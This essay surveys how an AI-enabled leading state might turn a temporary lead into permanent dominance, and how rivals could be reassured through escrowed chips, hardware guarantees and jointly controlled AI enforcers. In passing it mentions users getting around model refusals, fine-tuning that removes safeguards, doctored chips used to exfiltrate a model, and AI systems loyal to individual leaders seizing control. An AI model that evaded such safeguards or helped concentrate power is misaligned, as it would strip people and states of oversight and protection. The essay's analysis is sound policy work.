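Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an actor that could collect the rest would gain far more from space than from anything its neighbours own. Forethought considers how this might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. A country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up unless it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources. Space could also widen the lead if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, but Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but no existing authority could enforce this against a dominant actor.

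The sunlight that falls on Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but it would give everyone else at least as much energy as they have now. The leader would give up almost nothing by leaving it to them. If the leader always wanted more, though, it would take that sunlight too unless it would lose more than it gained by doing so. It could also deprive them of the sunlight without attacking, by building solar collectors that shaded Earth.

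People might also use space as a refuge, but they would have to reach it first, and one American company, SpaceX, already launches most of the mass that reaches orbit. Settlers could need a stronger party's permission to launch, as European governments did for their satellites in the 1960s.

It is unclear whether distance would protect an established settlement. An attacker would have to carry its weapons and fuel a long way, while the defenders could use local resources. The defenders would probably also have plenty of warning, since an attack launched from Earth at the speed of *Voyager 1* would take just over three years to reach a settlement near Saturn.

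Faster weapons would reduce that warning. If an attacker one light year away launched a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light, the defenders could see the launch nine years before the weapon arrived. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, they would have about 40 days. Faster weapons are also more destructive. A one-kilogram object moving at a tenth of the speed of light has about as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT, and a sealed habitat could be easy to destroy.

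An attacker that wanted to capture a settlement would have to slow down on arrival, which takes more fuel and gives the defenders a better chance. Distance may therefore protect a settlement's property better than its inhabitants' lives. A leader that already had more resources than it could use would have little reason to attack, unless it feared that the settlement would grow into a rival.

The leader's technology would also keep improving after the settlers left. The hills of Southeast Asia sheltered people from the state until governments had roads and aircraft, and faster ships could similarly bring a distant settlement within the leader's reach. People who set out early in slow ships might find that the leader had arrived before them.

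## Whether protection can be fixed before the gap opens

Weaker parties have the most bargaining power early on, while the leader still needs their factories and markets and still fears what they could do to stop it. But the leader would have to keep its side of the bargain later, when it no longer needed or feared them. An early deal therefore protects them only if something would still make the leader keep it then.

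### Victors who bound themselves

Leading states have sometimes accepted limits on their own power. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) examines what states did with the sudden advantage of winning a major war. A victor can dominate the others, go home and leave them to their disputes, or build institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. Ikenberry found that the victors of 1815, 1919 and 1945 made increasingly elaborate attempts to build institutions. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO.

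Economists explain such restraint as a way to keep other countries from building substitutes. Ikenberry puts more weight on weaker states' fear that the victor would dominate or abandon them, and on the victor's desire for an order that would last. He compares the result to a constitution, which lets a party lose an election without losing everything. In his account, a larger imbalance of power makes a deal more likely, because the victor is better able to give up some immediate gains and the other states have more to fear without a deal.

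He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly, since foreigners can see how they make decisions and have some chance to influence them. After 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Russia's policy, for instance, depended on the personal and eccentric views of Tsar Alexander.

An AI leader may have less reason to make this kind of deal. A victor benefits from locking in favourable rules early if it expects its advantage to fade, but a leader whose advantage is growing might get better terms by waiting.

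Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's book, doubted that institutions such as NATO limit a hegemon's power. The second Trump administration has tested this. Brookings' *Whose rules?* observes that the US withdrew from far fewer institutions than expected, even though the administration challenged negotiated trade rules and the ban on taking territory by force. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) puts more weight on the withdrawals, which include exits from UN bodies and from agreements on climate and human rights. Even if an institution survives, it gives a weaker state little protection if the hegemon no longer follows its rules.

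In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry told Maben (2026) that the order's collapse had become more likely, though he called its institutions "very hard to kill". The United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress, but a president can make the alliance much less useful. Ikenberry also expects lasting mistrust, because other countries now know that Americans may again elect a president who rejects the system.

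### When strength makes threats fail

A leader might still accept limits if its strength made other countries harder to deal with. States usually threaten opponents much weaker than themselves, yet often fail to get what they demand. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a target that gives in loses its reputation for standing firm, which could invite further demands. The stronger state could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser thinks strong states tend to offer too little because they underestimate how much giving in would harm the target.

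In autumn 1939 Joseph Stalin demanded islands, a naval base and border territory from Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The war lasted more than three months, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in it, according to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Despite inflicting these losses, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded.

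Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler explanation for such refusals. A target that expects more demands whatever it does has nothing to gain by giving in. Greater power makes a state's threats more credible but also makes it harder to believe that the state will stop making demands.

They tested this in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans how the United States should respond if China demanded recognition of its claim to some islands that Japan controls. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Reading that China had kept the deal made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

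Respondents who read that China had military superiority in the region believed its promise less and its threat more. The effect on belief in the threat was about twice as large, so on balance they were more inclined to give in. Officials might have answered differently from ordinary citizens. Still, the result suggests that a very strong leader could often get its way without being trustworthy, so the difficulty Sechser describes may not be enough to make such a leader accept limits.

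### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

The leader has a stronger reason to reassure rivals that could attack or sabotage it before it pulls ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince such rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that this would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely. This also matters for American companies, because rivals may see them as part of the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American national power.

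One obstacle is that the leader's power would grow. Its behaviour today, when other countries can still resist, is weak evidence of what it would do once they could not. A financial penalty that looks enormous now might also be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

The leader's intentions could change too. After defeating Austria, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck took none of its territory, and he later signed treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. Cebul and colleagues credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia, but Bismarck's successors undermined the policy.

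Patell and Guest give a condition for when a rival should hold back despite this risk. If a preventive war would cost the rival c, and the leader's later aggression would cost it V, the rival should hold back only if it puts the chance of that aggression at or below

c/V.

If c is 20 and V is 100, the limit is 20 percent. If every American presidential election had a 10 percent chance of producing a government that would use its advantage aggressively, the total risk would be 19 percent after two elections and 27 percent after three. The risk would exceed the limit by the third election, so complete trust in the current president would not be enough.

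A leader might try to prove its good intentions by spending money, for instance on a neutral AI research centre. Economists call this a sunk cost, because the leader pays it whatever it does later. Suppose a preventive war would cost either type of leader 50, and dominating its rivals would be worth 200 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would spend up to 50 to avoid the war. The aggressive leader would spend up to 250, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate. Any sum large enough to discourage the aggressive leader would therefore discourage the restrained one too.

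Spreading the payments over many years makes no difference if the leader has to make them however it behaves, because rivals would still see the same payments from both kinds of leader. Patell and Guest call such payments instalment costs.

A penalty works better if the leader pays only when it breaks its promise. In this example, a penalty above 200 would stop even the aggressive leader, so rivals would not need to know which kind of leader they faced.

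A public promise creates such a penalty, because breaking it damages the leader's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments can refuse further deals, but that hardly matters to a country that no longer needs them.

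Congress could make a promise politically harder to break at home by insisting on a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill, which never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers.

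### Assets in other hands

An escrow arrangement could penalize a leader for breaking its promise without relying on reputation. The leader would hand valuable assets to a third party, which would return them if the leader kept its promise and otherwise keep or destroy them.

| Type of cost | Leader pays if it keeps its promise | Leader pays if it breaks its promise | Could it restrain an aggressive leader? |
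|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instalment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reputational | No | Yes | Only if the loss exceeds the gain from aggression |
| Escrow | No, apart from the temporary loss of the assets | Yes | Only if the loss exceeds the gain from aggression |

*Based on Patell and Guest's analysis.*

If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then. Patell and Guest suggest housing some of the leader's AI chips in a country it does not control. The leader could use them remotely, so it would not need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked anyone. Another option is to return the assets a set number of years after the leader's AI reaches some threshold, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

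Growth could make the penalty too small. A leader that lost 30 percent of its chips would still have 70 percent, and if its computing power doubled every year, it would regain its old total in about six months. The leader could keep the penalty large by moving more chips abroad as its total grew. Patell and Guest also mention depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as historical artefacts, though few aggressive governments would give up domination to protect them.

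The leader might also take its chips back by force. If the host destroyed them as soon as it noticed an attack, the leader would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time, which is harder. But the host would have to be willing to defy a far stronger country, so one that relied on the leader for its defence would be a poor choice.

A machine could impose the penalty instead, for example by cutting power to the leader's military data centres when its sensors detected a first strike. It would act automatically, whereas a host might hesitate. However, a false alarm or evidence faked by a rival could leave the leader defenceless.

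### Weapons and AI systems with built-in limits

The leader could also make aggression harder. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent offensive use. For example, a missile might disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to stop individuals from launching them without authorisation, but the government itself can still attack.

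Rivals would need to check that the leader had not removed the limits and did not have enough ordinary weapons to attack without the shields. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack must be able to detect one. The leader could feed it false evidence of an attack, and a rival could hide a real one. A geographical limit is simpler because the weapon only has to detect its own location. But that limit would also stop the leader from hitting the bases a rival was attacking from.

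AI systems could have similar limits. Patell and Guest suggest that developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the specifications that describe how they want their models to behave. A model that followed this rule would refuse to help plan a conquest. Developers cannot yet guarantee such refusals, because users keep finding ways around them and anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply train them away. Rivals would also need to know that the leader had no secret model without the rule.

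Even a model that always refused to design weapons might discover a material or sensor that made a new weapon possible. Forbidding all research with military uses would block much useful science.

The rule would also have to carry over when AI systems develop their successors. Each model could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest warn that this would be technically very difficult, and also dangerous because the same method could make a badly chosen or malicious rule permanent.

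### How much reassurance is enough

These measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain both that the leader would gain a decisive advantage and that the leader wanted to use it. Patell and Guest find that restraint is much easier to demonstrate when rivals are uncertain about the leader's capabilities and intentions.

Suppose a rival would lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 if the United States gained a decisive advantage and used it. The rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so. It should then hold back as long as it thinks the United States is no more than 80 percent likely to use the advantage. If the rival were certain the United States would get the advantage, the limit would be 20 percent.

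Several weak measures might therefore be enough together, such as consistent diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint, and more oversight by Congress. They may not have to be permanent, since a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs reassurance only until then.

However, rapid progress in AI could remove much of the helpful uncertainty. If the rival raised both estimates to 90 percent, the limit would fall to about 25 percent. The leader would then have to be far more convincing, just as it had more to gain from breaking its promise. Some measures could also remove the uncertainty. For example, new rules for AI superweapons might lead the rival to think that the United States expected to build them soon.

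Uncertainty can also lead a rival to attack without evidence that the other side is arming, as in Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming. Restraint is easiest to demonstrate when rivals doubt the leader will gain a decisive advantage and are confident they would detect it in advance.

### Guarantees built into chips

Rivals could be more confident if AI chips provided proof of how they were used. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips sealed in a tamper-resistant casing with an additional processor. The processor could verify claims about what the chip had done, or block uses that broke an agreement.

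One use is a sovereignty guarantee, which would let the leader keep its lead while assuring others of their safety. The leader might promise not to develop technology that would undermine others' nuclear deterrents. Verifying this could require monitoring its entire research system, because nobody knows in advance which inventions would be dangerous. Such monitoring might become more feasible if AI systems running on these chips did most of the research, but it would be very intrusive.

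The leader might also promise not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Chips inside a drone could show that its software would refuse to take part in an attack. Aarne and Petrie rank this among their most speculative ideas, partly because offence and defence can be hard to tell apart. A strike on an enemy's missile base, for example, might count as either.

A balance-of-power guarantee would instead limit the gap. Countries could cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, or share access to the best models. They could also give each bloc a veto over the others' chips, which would stop working unless every bloc kept renewing the chips' licences.

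The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee to a balance-of-power guarantee, which would require it to give up a large advantage. Aarne and Petrie think weaker states may do better to use their military and economic leverage early to demand a balance-of-power guarantee. If these states accepted a sovereignty guarantee and the leader later invented a weapon the guarantee did not cover, they might be too far behind to renegotiate.

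A veto would also hold its value better than a fixed deposit in escrow, because a leader with a hundred times as many licensed chips would lose a hundred times as much if the others refused to renew the licences. But the veto would lose its force if the leader could secretly make enough unlicensed chips.

Each side would worry that the other had secretly built in a way to bypass the restrictions. People have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening encryption standards, for instance. To guard against this, rival blocs could each make a casing and put one inside the other, or each could design the casing for the other's chips.

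Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. That would help against large-scale cheating, but a single doctored chip, which inspectors would almost certainly miss, might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Governments would then have to replace or track the chips already in use, so they would lack this protection if a gap opened before then. They could start by capping each country's total computing power, which Aarne and Petrie say would require only good tracking of the chip supply.

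### AI systems as enforcers of a settlement

Rival states keep large armies partly because nobody can enforce a promise to disarm. AI systems might eventually be able to enforce one. Two rivals could jointly train a system, inspect it and give it control of weapons, with instructions to uphold a settlement between them. The American states did something similar when they handed much of their military power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never done it.

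The rivals would not have to trust the system completely. A government that expected a war, or to fall hopelessly behind within months, might accept some risk that the system would fail. The rivals could begin with joint control of one type of weapon and add other types if that worked. But inspecting a model's parameters does not yet show how it will behave, and one rival could subtly sabotage its training.

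Such a settlement would also lock in the balance of power at the time of signing. Suppose the leader could get 60 percent of what the two countries are dividing if it signed today, and 90 percent if it waited three years, but only 30 percent if waiting led to war. The leader should sign for 60 percent only if it thinks waiting is more than 50 percent likely to lead to war. If the weaker country offered 75 percent, the leader should sign if it thinks that chance is above 25 percent. The weaker country may therefore have to accept much less than its present strength would justify.

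Countries with little military power when the great powers signed might get almost nothing. If the AI systems were loyal to particular leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could even take everyone else's property and make the arrangement permanent.

War might also come before AI systems were capable or trusted enough to enforce a settlement. As the stakes rose, both sides would have more reason to negotiate, but a country that feared losing everything would also have more reason to attack. It is unclear whether AI will help governments make binding agreements before it gives one of them a decisive advantage.
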